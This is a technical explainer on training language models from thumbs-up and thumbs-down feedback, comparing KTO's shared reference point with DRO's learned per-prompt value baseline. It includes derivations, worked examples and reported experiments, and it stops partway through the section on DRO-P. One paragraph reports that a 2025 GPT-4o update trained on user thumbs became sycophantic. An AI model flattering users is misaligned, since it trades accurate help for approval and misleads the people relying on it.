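# Shared reference points versus learned value baselines for training language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback

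## Why a single rated response needs a baseline

Unpaired binary feedback is training data for language models in which each item holds a prompt, one response and a mark of good or bad, such as a user's thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a chatbot's reply. There is no second response to compare with the first. Two methods from 2024, Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) and direct reward optimization (DRO), train a model directly on such data. They differ mainly in their baseline, the level a response is compared with during training.

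A single rating needs a baseline because users approve of nearly everything on some prompts and nearly nothing on others. A thumbs-up on an easy prompt is therefore weaker evidence of a good response than a thumbs-up on a hard one. Simply encouraging responses that get a thumbs-up and discouraging those that get a thumbs-down ignores this difference. The standard mathematics of training from human feedback gives an exact formula for the right baseline, but nobody can evaluate it from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings alone.

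### Where the marks come from

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the established way to train a model on human judgment, mostly uses comparisons, in which an annotator reads two responses to one prompt and picks the better one. Comparisons are expensive to collect; in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert puts a smaller contract with a data vendor at about $500,000. Deliveries take about six weeks, and the buyer should expect to discard a good part of the early batches. Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), who introduced DRO in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, add that comparison gets harder as models improve, because the annotator then has to tell two strong responses apart.

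Developers spend almost nothing to collect a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, since the user has already read the reply. Lambert lists positive or negative ratings of single responses among the most common ways to collect feedback on models in public use. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes such data as "more abundant, cheaper, and faster to collect" than preferences. When a user of its Claude models clicks a thumb, Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may train on it. Other user actions can also serve as ratings. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its suggestion model on which suggestions programmers accept and which they reject. That model handles more than 400 million requests a day, though it shows a suggestion only when its confidence is high enough.

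The abundance comes from heavy traffic, because individual users rarely react. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used the heart-emoji "Love" reactions that people leave on replies from Meta's AI chatbot. Only about 0.1% of replies got one. The researchers still assembled a training set of a million examples, raising the share of loved responses to 10% and counting every response without a heart as a negative.

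Thumbs ratings are easy to collect, but they have their own defects. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model with an extra reward signal that drew on ChatGPT thumbs, then began withdrawing the update within days because the model had become noticeably sycophantic. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said that the signal was often useful, but that user feedback can favor agreeable responses and had likely amplified the shift. No choice of baseline fixes this problem, because a baseline determines how much a rating counts without correcting the rating itself.

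### The objective and its optimum

Training starts from a model that can already answer prompts. A frozen copy of it serves as the reference model, and the copy whose weights change is the policy. A response's log-ratio is the natural logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model. Every log-ratio is zero when training begins. Doubling a response's probability raises its log-ratio to log 2, about 0.69, and halving the probability lowers it to −0.69. The average log-ratio over responses sampled from the policy is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is never negative and measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model.

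RLHF looks for the policy that maximizes

average reward − tau × KL divergence

The reward is a number for how good a response is. If a developer scores a thumbs-up as 1 and a thumbs-down as 0, the true reward of a response is the share of users who would approve of it, and each rating is a noisy measurement of that share. The regularization strength, tau (beta in some papers), sets how heavily the policy is penalized for drifting from the reference model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for this penalty: the reward is accurate only on text similar to what it was fitted on, and without the penalty the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

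This objective has an exact solution, and Lambert derives it in a few lines. Take the reference model's probability for each response and multiply it by exp(reward / tau). Good responses gain more than bad ones, but the products no longer sum to one, so divide each of them by their total, Z, which statisticians call the partition function. The result is a proper probability distribution over responses. A little algebra then turns the objective for one prompt into

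tau × log Z − tau × (KL divergence of the policy from that distribution)

The policy has no influence on Z. All it can do is shrink the second term, which reaches zero when the policy matches the distribution exactly. That distribution is therefore the optimal policy, and taking its logarithm gives the equation on which everything later depends:

log-ratio = (reward − V*) / tau

V* = tau × log(the reference model's average of exp(reward / tau))

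V* is the log-partition function. *Value-Free Policy Optimization via Reward Partitioning* (2025) relates the two notations by V* = tau log Z. The second term of the objective is zero at the optimum, so V* is also the highest score any policy can reach on the prompt. This is why reinforcement-learning researchers call it a value. It depends on the prompt but not on the response.

V* is the baseline for judging a response's reward. The optimal policy makes a response more likely than the reference model did if its reward is above V*, and less likely if its reward is below. The size of the change in log-probability is the reward's distance from V* divided by tau.

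### An easy prompt and a hard prompt

Suppose the reference model has only two possible responses to an easy prompt, both equally likely. All users approve of one, and 80% approve of the other. It also has only two equally likely responses to a hard prompt, but 20% of users approve of one and nobody approves of the other. With tau set to 1, V* on the easy prompt is the logarithm of the average of e^1 and e^0.8, or about 0.905. On the hard prompt, it is the logarithm of the average of e^0.2 and e^0, or about 0.105.

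| Prompt | Users who approve | V* | Target log-ratio | Probability, reference → optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 100% | 0.905 | +0.095 | 50% → 55% |
| Easy | 80% | 0.905 | −0.105 | 50% → 45% |
| Hard | 20% | 0.105 | +0.095 | 50% → 55% |
| Hard | 0% | 0.105 | −0.105 | 50% → 45% |

Four in five users like the 80% response, but the optimal policy produces it less often than the reference model did, because the reference model could produce a better response to that prompt. The optimal policy produces the 20% response more often, even though four in five users dislike it, so a developer who looked only at the thumbs would get the direction of both changes wrong.

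Leaving V* out of the formula gives impossible probabilities. For the easy prompt, setting V* to zero gives 0.5 × e^1 = 1.36 and 0.5 × e^0.8 = 1.11, which sum to 2.47. V* is the logarithm of that sum, 0.905, which is exactly the correction needed to bring the total back to one.

V* is slightly above the average approval on each prompt (0.9 and 0.1) because the exponential gives extra weight to the better response. At tau = 0.1, the penalty for drifting from the reference model is small, and V* on the easy prompt rises to about 0.943. The target log-ratios become +0.57 and −1.43, and the optimal policy gives the better response 88% of the time. V* approaches the reward of the best response the reference model can produce as tau shrinks toward zero, and the plain average as tau grows. Even the exact average approval on a prompt is therefore not quite V*, though at tau = 1 the difference in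 this example is only 0.005.

### Why pairs avoid the problem

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, trains on pairs and never needs V*. Take two responses to the same prompt, A and B, and rearrange the optimum so that the reward stands alone:

reward of A = tau × log-ratio of A + V*

reward of B = tau × log-ratio of B + V*

V* is the same number in both lines, so subtraction removes it:

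reward of A − reward of B = tau × (log-ratio of A − log-ratio of B)

DPO combines this with the 1952 Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that an annotator prefers response A to response B depends only on the difference between their rewards. Training then raises the log-ratio of the chosen response relative to that of the rejected one, so each response acts as the other's baseline.

The difference in reward is 0.2 on both example prompts, so this equation treats the easy prompt and the hard one identically. Rafailov and colleagues prove that two reward functions have the same optimal policy whenever the difference between them depends only on the prompt. Here, each reward on the hard prompt is 0.8 lower than on the easy one, so treating the prompts identically doesn't change the optimal policy. This constant shift is also why the values in the last two columns of the table repeat.

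The drawback of this cancellation is that a pair determines only the difference between its two log-ratios, not their individual values. If only two responses were possible, the difference would determine both values, because the probabilities must sum to one, but a language model can write countless other responses. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) point out in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* that training on pairs often lowers the probability of both responses, and the lost probability moves to text that the data do not cover. If V* were known, each response would have its own fixed target.

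Unpaired feedback gives only one equation per prompt, so there is no second equation to subtract from it to cancel V*. That equation has a noisy reward on one side and the log-ratio and an unknown V* on the other. A thumbs-up could mean that the response is excellent or that the prompt is easy, and one rating is not enough to tell which. Richemond and colleagues conclude that in this setting V* "needs to be learned explicitly." V* remains in the equation as a matter of arithmetic, but the claim that a model has to learn it goes further, and KTO's design contradicts it.

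### What it would take to compute V*

Z is defined as a sum over every response the model could write, so computing it directly is impractical. Matrenok and colleagues show that Z depends only on the distribution of rewards that the reference model's responses earn on the prompt. One could therefore estimate Z by sampling some of those responses, scoring each one, and averaging exp(reward / tau).

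The number of samples this takes depends heavily on the rewards. If they follow a standard normal distribution and tau is 0.1, Matrenok and colleagues calculate that a usable estimate needs about 10^40 samples, because very rare responses with very high rewards dominate the average. Approval rates need far fewer because they lie between 0 and 1, so at the same tau no response can outweigh another by more than a factor of e^10, about 22,000. Reducing the noise to the size of Z itself would then take several thousand samples in the worst case, or a handful at tau = 1.

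For thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, then, the harder obstacle is scoring the sampled responses, because each one needs an approval rate and users have never seen them. A feedback log typically holds one response to a given prompt and one person's rating of it. That rating is a single noisy draw from the distribution whose exponential average defines V*, and the response may well have come from an older model instead of the reference model.

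When the data contain only one response and one rating per prompt, and V* can't be computed, a method needs a substitute for it. KTO uses one number for a whole batch of examples, an estimate of how far the policy has drifted from the reference model. DRO trains a second network to predict a number for each prompt. Other methods collect extra information about each prompt, or change the reward so that V* is known in advance.

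## The case for one shared reference point

KTO's baseline comes from psychology. In prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose between uncertain outcomes, a person judges an outcome by its distance from a reference point, and a loss counts for more than a gain of the same size. Ethayarajh and colleagues start from a formula that Tversky and Kahneman fitted in 1992 to people's responses to gambles:

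value of a gain = (outcome − reference point)^0.88

value of a loss = −2.25 × (reference point − outcome)^0.88

Both constants are medians of values that vary from person to person. For the median person, winning $100 has a value of about 58 units and losing $100 has a value of about −129. Winning $200 has a value of 106, less than twice that of winning $100. In KTO the outcome is a response, and its log-ratio takes the place of the dollar amount.

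Ethayarajh and colleagues call losses built on this template human-aware losses. DPO is one of them, and its reference point is the rejected response's log-ratio. They compared two human-aware losses with two others on models of 1.4 to 30 billion parameters. The human-aware losses did at least as well at every size, though the gap was statistically significant only from 13 billion parameters up. One of the two human-aware losses was a simplified version of PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, with a reward of +1 for every preferred response and −1 for every rejected one. It matched DPO on every model except the largest. Because such crude rewards worked this well, they reasoned that a well-designed loss might need only a good or bad label for each response.

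### The loss, term by term

The exponent in Tversky and Kahneman's formula makes training numerically unstable, so KTO replaces the power curve with the logistic function, σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^−u), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The loss for one example is

thumbs-up: lambda_D × (1 − σ(beta × (log-ratio − z0)))

thumbs-down: lambda_U × (1 − σ(beta × (z0 − log-ratio)))

The loss is low when a thumbs-up response's log-ratio is well above the reference point, z0, or a thumbs-down response's log-ratio is well below it. Two class weights, lambda_D for desirable examples and lambda_U for undesirable ones, replace prospect theory's loss-aversion coefficient of 2.25. Both default to 1, and developers adjust them mainly when one kind of feedback outnumbers the other.

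Beta sets how quickly the curve flattens on either side of z0. Suppose beta is 0.1 and z0 is 5. A thumbs-up response with a log-ratio of 5 has a loss of 0.5, one with a log-ratio of 15 has a loss of 0.27, and one with a log-ratio of −45 has a loss of 0.99. Values this large are realistic because a log-ratio adds up over all the tokens (word fragments) in a response. If each of 100 tokens becomes 10% more likely, the log-ratio is 9.5.

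How strongly a response affects training depends on the slope of the curve, which is steepest at z0. In the example, the response at −45 has the highest loss but only about a thirty-eighth of the effect of the response at 5. Changing z0 changes the size of each response's effect but not its direction, because a thumbs-up always pushes the response's probability up and a thumbs-down always pushes it down.

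### From a KL divergence to a batch average

In theory, z0 depends on the prompt. Ethayarajh and colleagues assume that people judge a response against everything else the model might have written, so they define z0 as the average log-ratio over the policy's responses to that prompt. This average is the KL divergence.

This choice has a connection to V* that helps explain why KTO can do without it. For the optimal policy, log-ratio = (reward − V*) / tau. Averaging both sides over the policy's responses to a prompt gives

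KL divergence = (average reward − V*) / tau

and subtracting this from the first equation gives

log-ratio − KL divergence = (reward − average reward) / tau

V* cancels, much as it does in DPO. In the earlier example, V* was 0.905 on the easy prompt and 0.105 on the hard one, but the optimal policy's KL divergence is about 0.005 on each, so one shared number would work equally well for both. However, the equation describes only the optimal policy, and KTO's loss does not pull log-ratios toward the values it gives.

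Computing the KL divergence properly would mean sampling new responses from the policy throughout training, which is slow. KTO instead makes one estimate for each microbatch, the small group of examples that a processor handles at once:

1. Shift the responses by one place, so that prompt 1 goes with response 2, prompt 2 with response 3, and the last prompt with response 1.
2. Compute the log-ratio of each mismatched pair.
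3. Average these log-ratios.
4. If the average is negative, replace it with zero, because a KL divergence cannot be negative.
5. Use the result as z0 for every example in the microbatch, and treat it as a constant, so that no gradient passes through it.

Suppose the mismatched log-ratios in a microbatch of four are 3, −1, 4 and 2. Their average is 2, so z0 is 2 for all four real examples. If the next microbatch gives −3, 1, −2 and 0, the average is −1, which is raised to 0 to give z0. The reference point is "fixed" only within a microbatch. It starts at zero, when the policy and the reference model are still identical, and can then change with every microbatch.

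Ethayarajh and colleagues deliberately pair each prompt with a response to a different prompt. People often pick the responses in a feedback dataset because they are clearly good or clearly bad, so their log-ratios on their own prompts are unusually large. The mismatch biases the estimate, because a KL divergence averages over text the policy would write itself, and the policy would almost never answer a question about taxes with a recipe. Clamping the estimate at zero adds an upward bias but makes it less noisy. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge both biases and reply that a person's own reference point is biased too, since people give too much weight to whatever they have judged recently.

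*KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization* allows the shared reference point, z0, to be set to zero throughout training in one common case. Many developers first put a model through supervised finetuning, in which it learns to imitate example responses. If KTO then uses those same examples as its desirable ones and the finetuned model as its reference model, the estimate of z0 soon falls to about zero anyway, so developers can skip it to save computation. The paper describes the estimate as necessary when there was no earlier finetuning or when the finetuning used different data.

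### What the design gains

The most obvious advantage of a shared reference point is simplicity. Like DPO, KTO needs only the policy and a frozen reference model, so there is no second network to train. Estimating z0 requires one extra forward pass on the mismatched pairs, and the only constraint is that each microbatch must hold at least two examples.

The flat ends of the curve are also useful. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that an example's contribution to the update shrinks to zero as its log-ratio moves far from z0 in either direction, provided that the gradient of its log-probability stays bounded. If the policy has made a thumbs-up response far less likely, the user may have clicked the wrong thumb, and KTO is then right to ignore the example. But the example may also be correctly labelled and hard to learn, and KTO still ignores it. Ethayarajh and colleagues accept that this can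 lead to underfitting, and recommend a lower beta and more passes over the data.

Users also contradict each other. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, A and B, and 60% of people prefer A. DPO's optimal policy multiplies the reference model's odds of A over B by (0.6 / 0.4)^(1/beta), which is about 58 when beta is 0.1. If the reference model wrote B 100 times as often as A, DPO's optimal policy still favors B, the minority's choice. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that every KTO update in this situation makes A more likely relative to B, as long as the two class weights are equal.

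This advantage is weaker than it first appears, because the theorem compares where DPO ends up with the direction in which KTO moves. DPO also moves toward A from the start, but it stops when the odds have grown by a factor of 58. KTO has no stopping point. With z0 held constant, it pushes toward A without limit whether the majority is 51% or 99%, though at different speeds, until the curve flattens. Whether that is desirable depends on how the developer wants the model to handle divided public opinion, and Ethayarajh and colleagues note that siding with the majority conflicts with many theories of fairness.

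*KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization* also proves that adding the same amount to every reward on a prompt changes neither the optimal policy nor anyone's preferences between responses. It does change how far the responses lie from a fixed reference point, and therefore how satisfied a Kahneman-Tversky user would be. A method that fits preferences perfectly can therefore miss what people value. The paper suggests this as a reason KTO's lead over DPO was wider with human judges than with GPT-4. Human judges preferred KTO's responses to the dataset's own 72.9% of the time, against 62.1% for DPO; GPT-4's figures were 65.2% and 60.0%. This explanation is speculative, since nobody measured the human judges' reference points.

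### Training without the reference point

Ethayarajh and colleagues tested the design by removing parts of it. They split each preference pair in UltraFeedback, a public dataset of scored responses, into one good and one bad example, then trained Zephyr-SFT on the examples for one pass. The model had already been finetuned on different data, so by their own rule the training needed z0. The table shows scores on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a set of hard reasoning tasks, along with the average over these two and four other benchmarks.

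| Training | GSM8K | BBH | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| None after finetuning | 39.0 | 46.3 | 35.9 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 | 36.1 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 | 39.9 |
| KTO with z0 = 0 | 49.5 | 49.0 | 38.1 |
| KTO with a curve that flattens only at the top | 42.5 | 43.2 | 36.4 |
| KTO with a straight line | 42.0 | 6.1 | 29.7 |

Setting z0 to zero lowered all six scores, but KTO still scored well above DPO. The shape of the curve mattered more. Replacing the S-shaped curve with one that flattens only at the top, as DPO's does, lowered the GSM8K score by 11 points, and replacing it with a straight line ruined performance on BBH. With a straight line, z0 has no effect because the slope is the same everywhere.

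The four-point drop on GSM8K is also weaker evidence than it appears. Every GSM8K score in this experiment is a multiple of half a point, which suggests a test of 200 problems. If so, the model solved eight fewer problems without z0, a difference that could be due to chance. Scores also fell by 3.6 points on BBH and by less on the other benchmarks, which makes a real effect more likely, though a modest one.

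KTO's other settings can matter as much as the reference point. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend a beta of 0.1 for most uses, 0.01 to 0.1 for a model already finetuned on the same data, and 0.1 to 0.5 when the reference model is already very capable. In the experiment above, raising beta from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered the GSM8K score from 53.5 to 45.0, twice the drop from removing z0. They found that KTO was most sensitive to the learning rate, the size of each training step. KTO usually needs a rate 2 to 10 times DPO's, and they suggest starting at 5 × 10^−6 with the AdamW optimizer. Too high a rate makes both good and bad responses less likely.

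### Does z0 restrain blunt changes?

Ethayarajh and colleagues argue intuitively that z0 should improve what the policy learns. If the policy bluntly raises the probability of good responses, the KL term also rises and the loss does not improve. To lower the loss, the policy has to learn what makes a particular response good.

Suppose the policy becomes more likely to write cheerful text whatever the prompt. The log-ratio of a cheerful response then rises about as much in the mismatched pairs, where the prompt is wrong, as it does with the right prompt. z0 therefore rises too, and the response gains nothing relative to it. The argument has two gaps. First, no gradient passes through z0, so the update doesn't penalize the rise in z0, and the example affects the policy as strongly as before. Second, the estimate uses only responses from the dataset. If probability moves to text outside the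 dataset, the true KL divergence can grow while z0 stays at zero.

Such a drift can happen in practice. In *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (2025), Guo, Li and Chen trained Pythia-6.9B, an open model, on Anthropic's public dataset of helpful and harmless conversations, with beta set to 0.1. Under KTO, the mean response length rose from 113.6 to 235.6 during training, and the win rate against the dataset's preferred responses, as judged by DeepSeek-V3, fell by 6.64%. DPO did worse, but under the paper's proposed method, both measures stayed close to where they started. In contrast, Ethayarajh and colleagues had reported that on Llama models that skipped supervised finetuning, response length stayed about the same under KTO and grew dramatically under DPO.

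Guo and colleagues hypothesize that the flat ends of the curve cause the problem. Early updates can make the policy forget responses that come up only later in the pass over the data. By the time a good response comes up, its log-ratio may be so far below z0 that the curve is nearly flat, and the policy can barely relearn the response. The same flatness also filters out wrong marks. The two better-behaved methods in their comparison use a curve that flattens only at the top, so a good response with a very low log-ratio still has its full effect on the update.

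The ablation on Zephyr-SFT suggests the opposite, since KTO's GSM8K score fell 11 points with this kind of curve. The two results come from different models and datasets, and neither team varied both the curve and the amount of label noise in the same experiment. Doing so would show when ignoring extreme examples helps.

The Pythia result is limited evidence against the reference point. Guo and colleagues first finetuned the model on the preferred responses from the same dataset, so z0 should be near zero and have little effect. They also used a learning rate of 5 × 10^−7, a tenth of the starting value recommended for KTO, though with a different optimizer. Tuning beta helped, and KTO did best at 0.03 among the values they tried between 0.001 and 0.1. Still, their finding shows that z0 does not reliably prevent drift in an ordinary setup, where a developer finetunes on good responses and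 then runs KTO on the same data with the default beta.

### How later work sets the reference point

Researchers who built on KTO in 2025 and 2026 mostly kept a shared reference point, but they no longer agree on how to compute it. *SLIME* (2026) describes the original estimate from mismatched responses. *Proximal Preference Optimization* (2026), a different method from Guo and colleagues' despite its name, gives KTO's z0 as the batch average of per-token log-ratios on the good responses, each paired with its own prompt. Ethayarajh and colleagues considered the log-ratios of these examples unrepresentative. *Bathys* (2026), which covers training AI agents that search for information, defines a single offset as the KL divergence averaged over all prompts and multiplied by beta. Its developers found KTO stronger and more stable than DPO on data from the same pool, and made it their main stage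 of preference training.

Some methods also use reference points for parts of a response. *Step-KTO* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2025) marks each step of a mathematical solution as right or wrong and gives the steps a separate KL reference point, alongside the usual one for the whole answer. After three rounds of training, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model solved 63.2% of a standard set of 500 problems, against 60.6% with ordinary KTO. The step marks may well account for this gain, since ordinary KTO doesn't use them. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (Nechnech, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applies the same design to computer code, with a reference point for individual functions.

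In robotics, *Preference Aligned Visuomotor Diffusion Policies for Deformable Object Manipulation* (2026) uses a version of KTO for diffusion models, which produce their output by gradually removing noise. Its reference term centers the reward and, like the one in the original KTO, cannot go below zero.

*LaneRoPE* (2026), a paper on models that reason along several parallel lines, drops z0. The stated reasons are that z0 takes extra computation and that the model starts out close to the one that generated the data. It replaces one side of the S-shaped curve with a straight line to keep the gradient from vanishing at the start of training. Guo and colleagues had also suspected a vanishing gradient, but mainly late in the pass over the data.

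The strongest experimental support for a shared baseline comes from a version that uses a batch average instead of a KL estimate. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (Jindal, Sang and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that fill in a whole text by steps instead of writing it from left to right. These models give only a noisy approximation of a response's log-ratio, and the extra passes needed to estimate a KL divergence would take a great deal of compute. The method therefore averages the log-ratios of the batch's real examples, good and bad together, and subtracts that average from each. Like z0, the average passes no gradient, but it can be negative and requires no extra passes.

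They compared this baseline with no baseline at three combinations of beta and learning rate, measuring how often a judge preferred the trained model to the original:

| Beta | Learning rate | No baseline | Batch average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 × 10^−6 | 55.5% | 64.8% |
| 0.1 | 1 × 10^−6 | 60.6% | 65.9% |
| 0.2 | 1 × 10^−6 | 57.4% | 64.7% |

The gains run from 5.3 to 9.3 percentage points and are attributed to centering, which keeps most examples on the steep part of the curve, where they still affect the model. If that explanation is right, a shared baseline can be useful without measuring how far the policy has drifted, as long as it lies near the middle of the log-ratios in the batch.

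## The case for a learned value for each prompt

DRO starts from the equation for the optimal policy and keeps V*, which KTO omits. Richemond and colleagues train a network to predict V* for each prompt. They argue that KTO's simplifying assumptions bias it toward worse policies, and they describe KTO as assuming the same partition function for every prompt in a batch. That description is loose, because z0 estimates a KL divergence and the partition function never appears in KTO's loss. Their underlying objection is still reasonable, because KTO uses a shared baseline for prompts with different values of V*.

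### From the optimum to a squared loss

For the optimal policy, the log-ratio of every response equals (reward − V*) / tau. Multiplying by tau and moving everything to one side gives

reward − V* − tau × log-ratio = 0

With any other policy, or a wrong guess V in place of V*, some responses leave a remainder. DRO squares this remainder, the gap, and averages it over the dataset:

gap = reward − V − tau × log-ratio

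loss = ½ × average of gap²

The reward comes from the dataset, the log-ratio from the two language models, and V from the value network. Training needs no reward model or newly sampled responses.

For the easy prompt from earlier, tau is 1 and V* is 0.905. If V is already correct, a thumbs-up (reward 1) pulls the response's log-ratio toward +0.095, and a thumbs-down (reward 0) pulls it toward −0.905. The response that 80% of users like gets four thumbs-up for every thumbs-down, so a squared loss settles at the average of the targets, 0.8 × 0.095 − 0.2 × 0.905 = −0.105, which matches the exact formula.

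A thumbs-up always pushes a response's probability up in KTO, but in DRO a thumbs-up on this prompt pushes it down once the log-ratio passes +0.095, so every response has a point where it stops moving. But under DRO's squared loss, an example's pull grows in proportion to its gap, so if a user clicks the wrong thumb on a response already near its proper target, the example pulls it strongly in the wrong direction. KTO's curve limits how hard any one example can pull.

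Richemond and colleagues prove, as their Theorem 1, that the optimal policy and V* are together the only pair that minimizes this loss. The condition is that the process that produced the dataset can write the same set of responses as the reference model. The proof takes three steps:

1. An average of squares cannot be negative, and the optimal policy with V* makes every gap zero, so this pair is a minimum.
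2. Suppose another policy and another V also make every gap zero. Then the policy's probability for each response must be the reference model's probability times exp((reward − V) / tau).
3. Those probabilities have to sum to one, and V* is the only value of V that makes them do so. V is therefore V*, and the policy is the optimal one.

The third step depends on this condition. If the reference model can write responses that never appear in the data, the loss doesn't constrain their gaps, and the requirement that probabilities sum to one no longer fixes V. Any real dataset contains only a tiny fraction of the possible responses to a prompt, so the theorem describes what DRO would reach with unlimited data. Noise in the ratings is less of a problem for the theory because it adds an amount to the average loss that depends on neither the policy nor V. The same policy and V therefore still minimize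 the loss, with each response's approval rate as its reward.

The theorem also simplifies training. V* and the optimal policy determine each other, but training doesn't have to enforce that link. Each network can follow its own gradient, and the link holds once the loss reaches its minimum.

### What an error in V does to the policy

A trained network only approximates V*. To find out how much this matters, Richemond and colleagues consider a policy trained to its best possible loss against a V that is fixed and wrong. For any given policy, the V that fits a prompt best is the average of reward − tau × log-ratio over the responses in the data. Their Proposition 1 uses the distance between V and this best fit to limit how far each of the policy's log-probabilities can be from the optimal policy's:

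error ≤ (2 / tau) × the largest value, over all responses, of |(best-fitting V − V) × (1 − policy's probability / data's probability)|

The data's probability is how often the process behind the dataset would produce that response. The bound shrinks as V improves, as DRO requires. It also falls to zero, however bad V is, when the policy produces responses with the same frequencies as the data. A smaller tau loosens the bound, so the same mistake in V allows ten times as much error at tau = 0.1 as at tau = 1.

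On the easy prompt, the optimal policy gives the better response 55.0% of the time. If the data contain both responses equally often and V is stuck at 0.5, about 0.4 too low, the policy with the lowest loss gives the better response 53.6% of the time. If V is instead stuck at 1.3, about 0.4 too high, the figure is 58.0%. A low V makes both responses look better than expected, so training pulls the policy toward the mix of responses in the data, here an even split, while a high V makes both look worse than expected and pushes the policy away from that mix.

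These errors are small because the example has only two responses, so one can't become less likely unless the other becomes more likely. A language model can produce many other responses, so if V is too high, training can lower the probability of every response in the dataset and shift it toward text that nobody has rated.

### Why V does more than reduce noise

Baselines are standard in reinforcement learning, where they are usually used just to make updates less noisy. The policy generates its own responses, and training changes the log-probability of each one in proportion to its reward minus a baseline. Any baseline that depends only on the prompt leaves the average update unchanged, so a bad one merely slows training down.

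This works only because the policy wrote the responses. Suppose it writes response A 80% of the time and response B 20% of the time. Following the gradient of A's log-probability changes A's logit, the raw score behind its probability, by +0.2, and following the gradient of B's changes it by −0.8. Averaged over the policy's own responses, these changes cancel:

0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0

In a fixed dataset where A and B are equally common, they don't:

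0.5 × 0.2 − 0.5 × 0.8 = −0.3

Subtracting V from every reward therefore adds 0.3 × V to the average change in A's logit, regardless of how users rated either response. Removing V or replacing it with another number would change the final policy. This is Richemond and colleagues' main argument for keeping V in the update.

The penalty for drifting from the reference model has a similar problem. DRO penalizes the squared log-ratio, and half that penalty has the same average gradient as the KL divergence only if the policy generated the responses. *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (Tang, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), whose team includes two of DRO's lead authors, demonstrates this in a small simulation that trains on responses from the reference model. An ordinary policy gradient with a KL penalty did not reach the optimal policy, but a method built on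 DRO's optimality condition did. Both methods subtracted a baseline, so the simulation tests the penalty more than the baseline.

*Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (Cao, Yuan and Xie, 2026) provides the best theoretical support for the baseline itself. It studies a broad class of updates that learn from another model's responses. With a KL penalty, it proves, the optimal policy is a resting point, where the average update is zero, only if the baseline equals V* at the optimum or each response's weight equals, up to a constant, the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the data. That weight is the product of one ratio per token, and its variance typically grows exponentially with the length of the response, so the baseline is the practical option for long responses.

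This supports DRO's claim about what the baseline must be, but it doesn't show that a network must learn it. Cao and colleagues estimate the baseline by averaging over several responses to the same prompt. They also find that setting it slightly too low can be useful. Subtracting a constant from the baseline adds a pull toward the responses in the data, as in the example where V was 0.5. Their guarantee then requires good data coverage only for the policy the developer wants to match, instead of for every policy the model could represent. In their analysis, the constant shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of prompts. The exact V* may therefore not be the best baseline when data is limited.

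### Training DRO-V

DRO-V is the practical version of the method, in which a policy and a value network learn together. For each example in a batch, it

1. computes the gap;
2. moves V for that prompt in proportion to the gap;
3. moves the response's log-probability in proportion to the same gap.

Suppose V is 0.6 for a prompt at the start of training, when the log-ratio is still zero. A thumbs-up leaves a gap of +0.4, so both V and the response's probability rise. A thumbs-down leaves a gap of −0.6, so both fall.

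Richemond and colleagues write the two gradients separately. The value network's gradient is that of an ordinary regression, with reward − tau × log-ratio as the number to predict. The policy's gradient has two parts:

(reward − V) × gradient of the log-probability

− (tau / 2) × gradient of the squared log-ratio

The upper line is a standard policy gradient with V as its baseline, and the lower one holds the policy near the reference model.

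Differentiating the loss also multiplies the policy's whole gradient by tau, but not the value network's. At tau = 0.1, this would shrink the policy's gradient tenfold. Richemond and colleagues multiply the policy's update by 1 / tau to undo this, and found that it worked better. They suspect that the loss is otherwise much more sensitive to one network's weights than to the other's. At their default of tau = 1, the correction has no effect. Their printed algorithm also omits the tau in front of the squared log-ratio, so a developer who copies it with any setting other than tau = 1 will train on a different objective.

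The DRO-V experiments used T5 models, an older Google family, with 770 million and 3 billion parameters. The data came from UltraFeedback, and the rewards were its numeric scores, rescaled to a mean of zero and a variance of one, so the results are for graded feedback. In principle the loss accepts a plain 1 or 0 equally well, but a thumbs-up carries less information than a score.

### One network or two

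The value network could share its weights with the policy. Richemond and colleagues tried this on the 770-million-parameter model, with PaLM 2, another Google model, as the judge. After 10,000 training steps, DRO-V with two separate networks had a win rate of 76.6% over the starting model. With a single shared network, the win rate was 55.5%, barely better than no training. In a direct comparison, the two-network version won 74.7% of the time. Both versions produced a value for each prompt. Giving the two-network version one value per batch instead lowered its win rate by 4.5 points.

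The single network used the policy's own logits as value outputs, so the same numbers had to serve as both next-token scores and estimates of V. That is a tight constraint, so its failure is only weak evidence against looser forms of sharing. *FlowRL* (2025), a method for training models to reason, also learns a partition function for each prompt, which it computes from the average of the language model's final-layer hidden states over the prompt. Richemond and colleagues do not report testing this design for DRO, though it could save most of the compute and memory that a second network needs.

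Unlike KTO, DRO-V trains a second network, which needs its own gradients and optimizer state. If the value network is as large as the policy, the memory for trainable weights, gradients and optimizer state roughly doubles. The developer can discard the value network after training, so the finished model needs no extra memory or compute to run.

### Removing the value network

Richemond and colleagues also looked for a version without V, which they call DRO-P. Replacing V with the best-fitting V from Proposition 1, which is an average over the responses in the data, turns the loss into

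½ × variance of (reward − tau × log-ratio) over responses to the same prompt

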